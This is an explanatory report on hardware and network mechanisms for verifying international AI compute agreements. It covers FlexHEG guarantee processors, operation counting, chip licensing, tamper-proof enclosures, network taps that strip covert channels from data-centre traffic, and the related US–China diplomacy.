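Suppose a lab wants to train a model on 10,000 AI chips, under an agreement that limits any run to $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The job would go through the system like this:

1. The lab declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a key to encrypt its output and sends that key only to the declared recipients. A chip outside the cluster might intercept the data but couldn't read it.
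2. The lab declares the computation. If every step is fixed in advance, the guarantee processor can check the whole plan before the run starts. A mixture-of-experts model chooses its steps according to the data, so the lab's software has to declare each operation as it happens.
3. The guarantee processor checks these declarations by repeating a random portion of the calculations and comparing the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The interlock checks transfers between chips, using cryptography to confirm who sent each message.
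4. The guarantee processor writes a signed *receipt*, which records what data went in, what came out and how many operations it took. Processors combine their receipts into broader ones.
5. The guarantee processor compares the combined receipt with the limit. If the run is within it, the processor signs a certificate that the model took fewer than $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, without giving the exact number. If the next operation would break the limit, the processor blocks it.

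The parties could leave out the blocking and use the system only for verification. A lab that broke the limit would then finish its run but have no certificate to show.

Petrie and Aarne consider step 3, when the lab declares operations one at a time, the most valuable part of the research and say it needs a lot more work. One difficulty is the volume of records, which they guess is 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, or nearly 800 terabytes for 10,000 chips over 90 days. The processors can't all store and analyse that much, so they have to summarise the records as they go. Petrie and Aarne worked out in detail how to do this for one rule, the limit on operations.

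### Counting operations across 10,000 chips

Suppose each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations per second and the run uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days. The total is

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}.$$

Each chip contributes about $3.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Adding these up is hard because chips constantly exchange results during training, and a simple running total would count the same work repeatedly. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, though the two chips have performed only 3,000.

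In Petrie and Aarne's method, each interlock instead keeps a log with a separate line for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. Before the run, the lab switches the chips off for long enough to clear their memory, and each interlock gives itself a new ID and a count of zero. It then updates its own line as its chip works, and attaches the whole log to any data it sends. When interlock $i$ receives a log from interlock $j$, it keeps the higher count for each chip $s$:

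$$L_i(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_i(s),\, L_j(s)\big).$$

The number of operations behind the data is the sum of the log's lines, $\sum_s L_i(s)$. In the small example, A's log has 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct 3,000.

Each line of the log takes about 28 bytes, 16 for the ID and 12 for the count, so the log is about 280 kilobytes for 10,000 chips and 30 megabytes for a million. That is small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange, but much larger than a short message, so some chips might have to report as groups.

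When training ends, the log attached to the final weights has 10,000 lines that add up to $3.1 \times 10^{25}$, and the lab gets its certificate. If the lab kept training at the same rate, it would reach the limit on day 145 and the interlocks would block further work.

The lab might try to cheat by stopping just short of the limit, saving the weights and loading them into a "new" run as if they were training data. Each interlock therefore logs the amount and hash of any data from outside. An auditor can inspect a dataset and vouch for its hash, or the rules could require proof that the data had already existed for some months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a three-month delay and a limit of $10^{26}$ operations per run, a lab would need at least 30 months to reach $10^{27}$ by restarting.

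The method still has gaps. The interlock has to get its own chip's count from performance counters, program code or power use, any of which an owner might falsify. The count may miss work that a chip never passes on, such as failed attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning. A lab could also train several smaller models, each under the limit, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting limits that account for this and making developers report what each run is for, since a cluster of similar runs would look suspicious. A count also can't reveal intent, because a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same on the chip whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

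### Licences and changes to the rules

*Offline licensing* lets the guarantee processor enforce decisions that depend on more than the computation itself. A chip works only while it has an unexpired licence signed by an authority. If a lab fails an inspection, the authority doesn't renew the licences for its chips. A remote "stop" command would be less reliable, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block it. The owner can deliver a licence by any route, so the system also works for chips without an internet connection.

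If a licence lasts three months, a lab that breaks the rules may be able to keep computing for nearly that long. Shorter licences reduce that time but give operators more work and the authority more power over operators. The device also needs a trustworthy clock. If it measured a licence in processor cycles, an owner could save up unused time by leaving chips idle.

Licences can also force owners to accept new rules, because each licence can specify the oldest version of the rule software that the chip may run. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept an update only if $k$ of $n$ named parties have signed it. With five states and $k = 4$, for example, no single state could impose or veto a rule. Changing a number within an agreed range might take fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. But an update can also change who votes and how many signatures the next update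 needs, so four states acting together could shut out the fifth.

Petrie and colleagues describe two ways to limit this power. An owner could make a *binding commitment* by putting a rule on its own chips that others can verify and that it can't remove for a fixed period. Devices could also have a *baseline ruleset*, which would always allow some uses, such as small clusters, even after a licence expired. The baseline is only a guarantee if nobody can force a change to it, which means that nobody could reliably fix a loophole in it.

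### Protecting the device from its owner

These checks are useless if the owner can open the device and copy its signing key, as academics did with confidential-computing servers in 2025. The reports describe *tamper evidence*, such as a seal that nobody can replace without leaving a trace, which may deter a party that fears getting caught. The device also needs *tamper detection* and a *tamper response* to protect it against a state that has openly left a treaty. Tamper detection uses sensors to detect an attack in progress, and the tamper response erases the keys or disables the chip.

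One kind of sensor is a fine mesh of conductors in the enclosure's walls. Drilling through it changes its electrical resistance or capacitance. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery keeps them running when the owner cuts the power. Another approach derives the device's secret key from the physical properties of the mesh, so that any damage destroys the key. This needs no battery, but reading the key can take seconds, while battery-powered sensors respond in milliseconds.

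Erasing the keys protects secrets and prevents false certificates, but the owner might still be able to use the AI chip without checks. To prevent that, the response has to ruin the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest either adding capacitors to existing hardware to send a damaging voltage through the chip, or building tiny one-time switches into new chips.

Heat and repairs make this harder for AI chips than for the small security processors that companies already protect in this way. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or coolant could also let tools in. Chips also fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Technicians who open the enclosures for each repair have regular opportunities to tamper with the chips. The operator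 could keep the enclosures sealed instead, but would then have to install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside.

When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such protection, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

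### The four engineering projects

The reports divide the development work into four projects. Petrie and Aarne's estimates add up to between 42 and a little over 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts into a working system.

| Project | Estimated effort | Main skills | Progress by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years | Hardware engineering, hardware security, data-centre operations | A proposal by Happel, a start-up developing a product, and a demonstrated tamper response |
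| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to assess existing network cards, 10–40 to design an open processor | Chip design and analysis | Open security-chip designs to build on, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra |
| Accurate record of the computation | About 24 person-years | Applied mathematics, firmware engineering | A prototype that measures power use |
| Automatic checking of rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for harder ones | Computer science, mathematics | The operation-counting method, on paper, and early experiments in telling workloads apart |

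The enclosure has attracted the most visible work. Cankaya and colleagues list Happel's 2026 work on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips among the proposed ways to verify compliance. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes TamperSec, a start-up that develops enclosures for AI hardware. The company claims its product prevents attackers from making even nanometre-scale modifications to a chip. The online directory PL Network lists a team that designs open, tamper-proof hardware and says it has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere.

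The tamper response has reached the demonstration stage. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas in 2025, Mehmet Sencan presented a mechanism that uses existing industrial components to physically destroy a GPU. Sencan argues that destruction gives stronger guarantees than erasing keys, and that ordinary components are cheaper and simpler than the experimental materials others have suggested. But data-centre operators also need to know how often such a device would go off by mistake. At one false alarm per hundred chip-years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose about 25 of them in 90 days. There appears to be no public test in which independent attackers tried to break a complete enclosure around a data-centre GPU.

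Progress on the other projects is mostly indirect. OpenTitan and Caliptra are older than the FlexHEG reports and would need substantial additions. Nvidia's Blackwell chips now encrypt the links between GPUs, as Petrie and Aarne anticipated, but the encryption is part of Nvidia's closed design. Kimpson's experiment with supply current is a small step towards automatic checking, though it only distinguished training from inference.

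### A backdoor, or a tool of repression

Even people who don't plan to cheat worry about a device that can stop a chip on a government's orders, because the government could use it to shut down a critic's computers or monitor what companies and citizens do with AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that such devices could help governments suppress legitimate activity if designers are careless.

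Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, lists as one of his requirements that the hardware provide no covert channel for surveillance. The original version would have enforced the rules entirely on the device, so no authority would have needed to know who owned a chip or where it was. It would also have restricted all future rules so that nobody could later add a requirement to report back.

By 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that early versions probably couldn't do this. Engineers would have to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, then write a layer of error-free code, because nobody could ever update it. Early devices would also need occasional inspections, which require a register of where the chips are.

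The reports offer political safeguards instead. If several major states have to approve every rule, no single one can use the system for its own ends. This protects states from each other, but it does less for citizens whose government wants a power that the other governments also want. Petrie and colleagues also argue that a device used only for verification gives states no coercive power they didn't already have. This is a better answer, provided nobody can force an update that adds enforcement later. But then the device can't stop a state that openly breaks the agreement, which was one of the main reasons for building it. Better engineering won't remove this tradeoff, so the designers have to choose how much of that ability to give up.

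A state that helped design the device might also sabotage it by hiding a flaw that would let the state disable a rival's chips or introduce subtle errors into their calculations. The design keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that no remote command can trigger the response, but this doesn't protect against every hidden flaw.

### Whether rivals would trust it

Publishing the design helps build trust, but a cleverly hidden weakness can survive years of public scrutiny. In the third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They think rivals might accept an existing design after reviewing it together and demanding a reason for every choice. This approach would work better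 for software and chip logic than for the enclosure, whose security is harder to prove, so states might have to design the enclosure together from the start.

If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor and every device would contain both. The device would lock if the two disagreed, so neither bloc could use a secret backdoor to approve a forbidden run. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, the duplication raises the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. However, either bloc could halt the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. A majority vote among three processors would stop a single rogue processor from doing this, but the blocs would need a third supplier they both trusted. They would also have to trust the factories, a problem that FlexHEG shares with attestation.

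### Whether it could arrive in time

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Building it into new AI chips would take much longer, as critics say. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to all leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the replacement would have finished between about the start of 2029 and early 2033.

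The proposed response is to retrofit existing hardware, which could take two to four years if the parts fit easily. A project that started at the end of 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2030. It would miss the original target but could still cover data centres already in use.

They consider the network card the most promising part to replace or reprogram. It already sits on the path between servers, often has encryption hardware, and can come from a different manufacturer than the GPU. Its main limitation is that it can't monitor traffic that stays within a rack. In one of Nvidia's current designs, 72 GPUs share direct links that bypass the network card. At the rate in the worked example, though, one such rack would perform only about $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 90 days, less than 1% of the full run. A large run would therefore have to send traffic through the network cards,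 though a small violation might fit within one rack. Replacing the cards would also be costly for the biggest cloud companies, which have their own network hardware.

Other retrofits are easier but weaker. A server's management module is simple to swap, but it isn't on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. New firmware could add licensing to existing chips without new parts, but the manufacturer would have to sign it, and an attacker with physical access can sometimes get a chip to accept unsigned firmware. If a treaty came suddenly, seals and cameras around existing servers might be the only measures ready. Building FlexHEG into the chip would give the best security, and a retrofit could serve until those chips arrived.

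### The people behind FlexHEG

Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple wrote the overview, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the two longer reports. The four had published *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* the previous summer, along with a short memo making the policy case, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). Aarne came to the project from chip policy. The overview's acknowledgments include Happel, Sencan and Gabriel Kulp of RAND, among others, so several people now working on hardware were in touch with the authors early on.

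Academic specialists in hardware security joined the work through the August 2024 workshop that led to the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which Petrie also worked on. One of the specialists, Vincent Immler, had co-written a survey of physical security enclosures in 2018, years before anyone proposed putting one around an AI chip.

The project still needs chip designers, firmware engineers and people who know how technicians maintain a data centre. TamperSec advertised for an electronic engineer, an embedded-systems engineer and someone to develop the business. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, Ammann argues that no ordinary company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives to build the whole system. She proposes an open three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype that industry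 could take over. Longview Philanthropy has offered to seed a FlexHEG organisation. By Petrie and Aarne's estimates, finishing the four projects in three years would take roughly 15 to 30 people.

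## Network taps for checking an AI treaty

FlexHEG depends on a processor that rival states would both have to trust. A *network tap* is a device on a data centre's cables that records or fingerprints the traffic, so it doesn't require changes to the AI chips. An AI cluster is of little use to its owner unless results can leave it. A verifier with a reliable record of all outgoing traffic can later ask the owner to account for that traffic.

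In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a detailed design called the Secure Gateway Device. It is meant for data centres with 100,000 or more AI chips that serve a language model to customers, and an operator could add it to an existing site.

### Where the device sits

Suppose a state has declared that one of its data centres only answers customers' questions. A question arrives encrypted over the internet. A gateway near the edge of the facility decrypts it and passes it through the internal network to a server, and the answer returns by the same route. The device goes between the gateway and the internal network, where the traffic is often unencrypted. Every link between the chips and the outside world, including links to the company's other sites, has to run through such a device.

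Some operators also encrypt their internal traffic. The device would then fingerprint the encrypted data, and the operator would save the keys and hand them over for checking after each session. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, Cankaya points out that this fails if the keys never leave a trusted execution environment, because then even the operator can't get them. Nvidia is extending this kind of encryption, so the features that make attestation possible could make taps harder to use.

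### Removing hidden messages

A cheating operator could hide a message in traffic that looks ordinary. For example, the computer that opens an internet connection picks a port number for it, typically from 28,232 options, so each choice could carry nearly 15 bits of secret information.

The device therefore contains an *active warden*, which rewrites the parts of a packet's header (its delivery information) that the sender could choose freely. The warden sets unused padding to zero and replaces port numbers with random ones. It also keeps a table of the replacements, about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program.

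Some of these numbers have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who can guess them can hijack the connection. But if either side supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. The prover and the verifier therefore make them together, using a *coin-flip protocol*:

1. Each side's device generates a list of random numbers and commits to it by sending the other side a hash.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their lists, and each checks the other's list against the hash.
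3. The devices combine the lists bit by bit, writing 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match.

If the prover's number is $a$ and the verifier's is $b$, the result is

$$r = a \oplus b.$$

With $a = 1011$ and $b = 0110$, for example, $r = 1101$. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before it sees the other's number, and $r$ is random as long as one of them is honest. The devices generate the numbers in bulk beforehand, so no packet has to wait for one. They use the numbers in a fixed order, so both sides can check that the warden used the right one.

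The timing of packets can also carry a message, so the warden holds them briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. If it releases a batch every 10 milliseconds on a 100 Gbit/s link, each batch can contain up to 625,000 small packets. An operator who varied only the batch size could send about 19 bits per batch, and would need more than 130 years to leak a terabyte. Packet order is a bigger problem, because just ten packets from ten connections can leave in 3.6 million orders, enough to encode nearly 22 bits. The warden therefore also fixes the order of the connections and the number of packets each one sends per batch. The operator could still signal by opening and closing connections, but much more slowly.

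### From a fingerprint to a challenge

A hash processor then hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator has to store the contents for as long as the agreement requires.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each packet carries one token of an answer and each hash covers 150 packets. If the model gives one customer an answer of 120 tokens and the next customer an answer of 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts at token 31. The operator records which answers, and which parts of them, went into each hash.

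Months later, the verifier picks the first hash at random and asks the operator to explain it. The operator looks it up and sends both questions and both answers to the verification cluster, where the verifier can't read them. The cluster runs the declared model on the questions, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the old one, the verifier can conclude that the declared model produced that traffic.

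These replays take little computation. If an operator had falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would probably expose it, and those checks cover about 480,000 tokens. At the speed the design assumes, one GPU generates that many in four minutes, although a large model needs several GPUs to run. The cluster can therefore be small, and the hard part is securing it.

The operator also needs protection from the verifier. If a hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary beforehand and look up the answer. Longer passages are safer, but not immediately. A specialised chip of the kind used to mine Bitcoin could try about $5.2 \times 10^{20}$ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that is enough to work through every plausible passage of up to

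$$\log_{1000}(5.2 \times 10^{20}) \approx 7 \text{ tokens}.$$

Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens per packet, or covering 100 packets with each hash.

### Why no processor needs both sides' trust

The hash processor serves the verifier but can read the operator's data, so the operator has to make sure that the processor sends out hashes and not secrets. The processor can send data out only through a single optical fibre, and a passive splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent. The splitter has no software or electronics to tamper with. Optical isolators let light through in only one direction, so the operator can watch the signal without changing it. The operator has the original data, so it can recompute every hash and compare it with the one the processor sent.

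The verifier's processor might still send correct hashes but hide a message in their timing, so the hashes pass through a re-timing device that the operator controls. The operator could use this device to alter the hashes, so a second splitter placed after it lets the verifier's processor check its output.

Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors and the behaviour of light in glass. This avoids having to prove that a chip has no hidden changes. Two governments can examine a splitter much more easily than a GPU.

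But a splitter reveals a leak without stopping it. A dishonest hash processor could send a 256-bit encryption key in place of a 256-bit hash, and the operator might notice only after the key had been sent. The operator could prevent this by having the re-timing device hold each hash until somebody had checked it. Otherwise the operator would have to rely on the verifier's fear of getting caught.

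### Storage and cost

The storage estimate assumes 100,000 Nvidia GPUs of the Hopper generation, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. Chat services commonly send each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. The outgoing traffic is then

$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 200 \text{ bytes} = 40 \text{ gigabytes per second},$$

or 320 Gbit/s. For scale, a full 100 Gbit/s link carries about 1.1 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), so this data centre would fill a little more than three of them.

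The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes over a year. At €500 per 28-terabyte hard drive, this would cost €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The verifier would need 200 petabytes for the hashes if the device hashed every packet separately, but only two if each hash covered 100 packets. Compression, or rebuilding the formatting instead of storing it, could cut the amount the operator has to store by several orders of magnitude.

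The taps are cheaper still. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 Gbit/s, and prices enough hardware to handle 100 times that much. The hardware is about 150 FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture, and 300 optical transceivers. Together they would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

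That margin of 100 covers the taps but not the storage. If the 100,000-GPU site in the first estimate sent 100 times more data, a year's worth of drives would cost €2.25 billion before any compression. The low storage cost therefore depends on the site sending mostly text. A data centre that generated video, or exchanged training data with other sites, could be much more expensive to monitor.

### What could still get out

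The model's output text is the largest remaining channel for leaking data. Replays aren't exact, so a cheater can hide a message in the choice between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get through. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could then leak 40 Mbit/s, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

This is a worst case, in which the attacker controls every answer. Cankaya's research note puts the figure for a well-constrained tap at only 100 bits per second, roughly. At that speed the same model would take 2,500 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 400,000, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough. Much depends on whether a model's answers can be replayed exactly. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes a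 large model's answers reproducible, supposedly with little loss of speed, so the gap may be closing.

The operator can also signal by faking hardware failures. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs might have about 96 real ones a day. If the operator chooses where each answer breaks off, it can send 13 bits per failure, or roughly 1,000 bits a day. That is far too little to steal a model but enough to send about four encryption keys.

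Small leaks matter because taps at the edge only make it difficult to get the results of hidden computing out, and don't detect the computing directly. Suppose replays account for 95% of what a 200,000-GPU cluster could have done in March. The other 5% is about 7.4 million GPU-hours. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, as in the FlexHEG example, that is enough for a training run of $10^{25}$ operations. The design puts no limit on hidden messages going in, so the owner could then leave the model where it is, send it questions disguised as customers' prompts, and leak out yes-or-no answers at one bit each.

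To catch this, a verifier would need other evidence of how busy the chips were, such as their power use or the traffic between them. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the device. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to watch for radio transmitters, signals on the power lines and messages sent through changes in temperature. Someone also has to find any data centres that the state hasn't declared.

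### Taps inside the data centre

Taps on the cables between chips would provide some of that extra evidence. A hidden training run on many servers has to move data between them, and an inspector could compare samples of that data with the declared work. Cankaya estimates that taps on the links to storage would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's total cost, and taps on the optical links between chips 0.2% to 1.5%.

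The traffic between chips is far too heavy to store in full, so these taps would record random samples. Copper cables are harder to tap than fibre, because a splitter can divide the light in a fibre without disturbing it much, while a tap on copper has to read the electrical signal and send it on. Engineers would need help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin.

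Chip makers are also connecting more chips with copper links, as in Nvidia's racks of 72 GPUs. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its own AI chips in one pod, so a large training run could finish without any data crossing a tap placed between pods. This makes the taps at the edge and on the storage links more important.

### The state of the engineering

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in Python at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of a 100 Gbit/s link. At 200 bytes per token, that is still enough for about a dozen GPUs, so speed shouldn't prevent a small demonstration. They propose one with a single AI server, an FPGA-based gateway and a verification server. They expect the work to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the engineers'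 time.

Most of the components already exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA devices to record trades, because regulators need complete, precisely timed records of traders who may be hiding something. Other engineers have built active wardens that run at 100 Gbit/s. These precedents are good evidence that the hardware can be fast enough, but weaker evidence that it can be secure. The earlier wardens assumed that one party could trust the device, and a dishonest trader doesn't have a government's resources. Cankaya and colleagues want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

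Of the five researchers, Cankaya was at MATS and a hardware governance lab in Oxford, and the others included people from the non-profit SaferAI, the company Martian and RWTH Aachen University. The engineering firm Amodo Design gave technical advice on taps and has started its own research.

### Where the larger proposals agree

Anyone designing a full system for checking a treaty has to decide how much to rely on taps. Baker and colleagues include them as one of six layers of verification. Monitoring devices suit chips that are already installed and insecure, whereas features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. The main open problem for taps is how to analyse what they record. An engineer would have to use the data that passed between a cluster's chips to show that the cluster did only the declared work.

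Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes two ways to produce the evidence. One uses existing confidential-computing features on the chips to make the hash commitments, and the other uses new hardware on the network. States could use both at once. If someone stole a signing key from a server, as researchers did in 2025, and used it to sign a false report, the network record would still contradict the report.

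Either way, the checks would take place in a *neutral mutually verified data centre*, which the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The prover would send in its data, the verifier would send in its tests, and only the results would come out. The host country could matter a great deal. For example, if the centre were in the United States and the agreement collapsed, the US government might be able to seize any Chinese data inside.

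In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also want to re-run work in a data centre that all parties trust, but call it "a tall order". They rely more on physical access, because inspectors and cameras can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. To find hidden computing power, they would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because developers can increasingly train a model across many small sites, which are easy to miss.

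The approaches in all three reports combine several kinds of evidence and need a secure place to examine secrets that neither side will show the other. The reports differ in how much detail they give about how long the preparation would take.

| Source | Available early | Needs longer preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baker and colleagues | Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence, with relatively little preparation | Technical layers, after substantial progress on open problems |
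| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Devices outside the chip, perhaps after several months of focused work | Reliable checks on data-centre computing, within a few years of serious effort |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, immediately | Most other methods, after years of research and development |
| Cankaya and colleagues | A small demonstration of the gateway, after a few months | A tested system at full scale, with no date given |

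These estimates are compatible because building a device takes much less time than installing it across an industry and convincing a rival that it works. The Oxford report's estimate of a few years also assumes that governments want the system, and if they don't, the time spent on engineering hardly matters.

### Limiting the bandwidth instead

MIRI's report also examines a simpler use of the network, *interconnect bandwidth limits*. Inspectors would let a group of chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips whose outside connection can carry the text of answers but is too slow for the updates that chips share during training.

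Some illustrative numbers show why this could work. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip and 200 bytes per token, 128 chips send out about 0.4 Gbit/s, so inspectors could set the limit at 0.5 Gbit/s. Now suppose the owner tries to train a model with 100 billion parameters across many such groups. At two bytes per parameter, each full update is 200 gigabytes, and one group would take

$$\frac{200 \text{ GB}}{0.0625 \text{ GB/s}} = 3{,}200 \text{ seconds},$$

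or 53 minutes, to send it. A run with 10,000 updates would spend about a year just sending them. A group training by itself wouldn't get far either. At the rate assumed above, 128 chips perform only about $4 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 90 days.

The inspectors would need physical access to make sure that nobody added a faster cable, but they wouldn't need to see code, store hashes or replay answers. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would be enough. But the limit also prevents permitted training, so it suits only data centres that have declared they won't train large models.

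Better training methods could also defeat the bandwidth limit. If the groups could share updates every 100 steps instead of every step without harming the model, the time spent sending them would fall from a year to less than four days. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. Inspectors could respond by requiring smaller groups or lowering the limit, but the connection would eventually become too slow for ordinary customers.

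### The Berkeley workshop

About 40 people attended a two-day workshop in Berkeley, apparently in early 2026, to plan what the field should build. They included independent researchers and people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, initiated the workshop.

Participants mostly agreed on a first version of the system. The prover declares its workloads, and the verifier checks them with devices added to the data centre and a verification cluster that lets very little information out. The system should work between great powers without either one trusting the other's chips. This design is close to the one Cankaya and colleagues published. Several engineering choices remained open, such as whether to build demonstrations with programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or with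 FPGAs, which are more secure. Participants also found a possible conflict with the strictest security standards for AI companies, which call for encrypted network traffic.

Agreement among 40 people who already work on verification is weak evidence that the design is sound. It may matter more for coordination, since the field is too small to develop several incompatible systems.

Participants also discussed when and how to involve Chinese researchers. They found that mainland China has a young but growing AI safety community and essentially no one working on verification for treaties. Chinese AI companies mostly don't express serious concern about the risks in public, and the participants weren't sure whether this reflected their real views or caution about speaking openly. The lack of verification researchers is a practical problem for network taps because, even if the design doesn't require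 trusted chips, Chinese engineers would have to examine the splitters, test the protocol and help guard the verification cluster. They are also more likely to trust a system they helped design.

### Whether to build it before there is a treaty

The obvious objection to this work is that no treaty is in prospect. The United States and China did begin to discuss AI risks in 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that the two governments issued after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese text calls it a dialogue on AI. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on AI development.

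Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Before the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to Chinese state outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

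The most specific result of the talks between Trump and Xi was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Network taps would do little to check such a promise. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on AI weapons as the hardest to verify and expects only limited verification even after five years of serious effort. It expects that the same effort would make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, but the two leaders have not announced any such rules.

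Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The American and Chinese governments are still competing over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. The newspaper expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

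People who build verification systems reply that the engineering has to come first, because governments won't hold back unless they can check on their rivals. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said he can imagine full restraint only in a world with truly reliable verification. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, including global cooperation.

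This reply has some historical support. The Oxford team points out that new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. But the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear weapons since 1969, so demand for these methods already existed. The Berkeley participants didn't expect verification alone to change governments' minds and couldn't agree on how much it would help.

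The possibility of a sudden political change is a better reason to prepare. Baker and colleagues point to the rapid cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, leaders might want an agreement within months, and could choose only from methods that engineers had already tested. Some demand for restrictions already exists. VOA reported that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

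Engineers who prepare early may build the wrong thing, because they don't know which rules a future treaty would contain and data centres may change before anyone signs one. Data centres are already changing as copper links and encryption spread. This risk is a good reason not to install taps everywhere now, but a much weaker reason not to build a prototype. A few engineers could build one in months, and even if it failed, they would learn which parts of the design need to change.

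## Who pays for the work

Without a treaty, no government has to buy network taps or tamper-proof enclosures, so even a small prototype needs someone willing to fund it. Philanthropists have paid for much of the early engineering. Public research agencies fund some related work, and investors back the parts that companies can already sell.

### Applying for a grant

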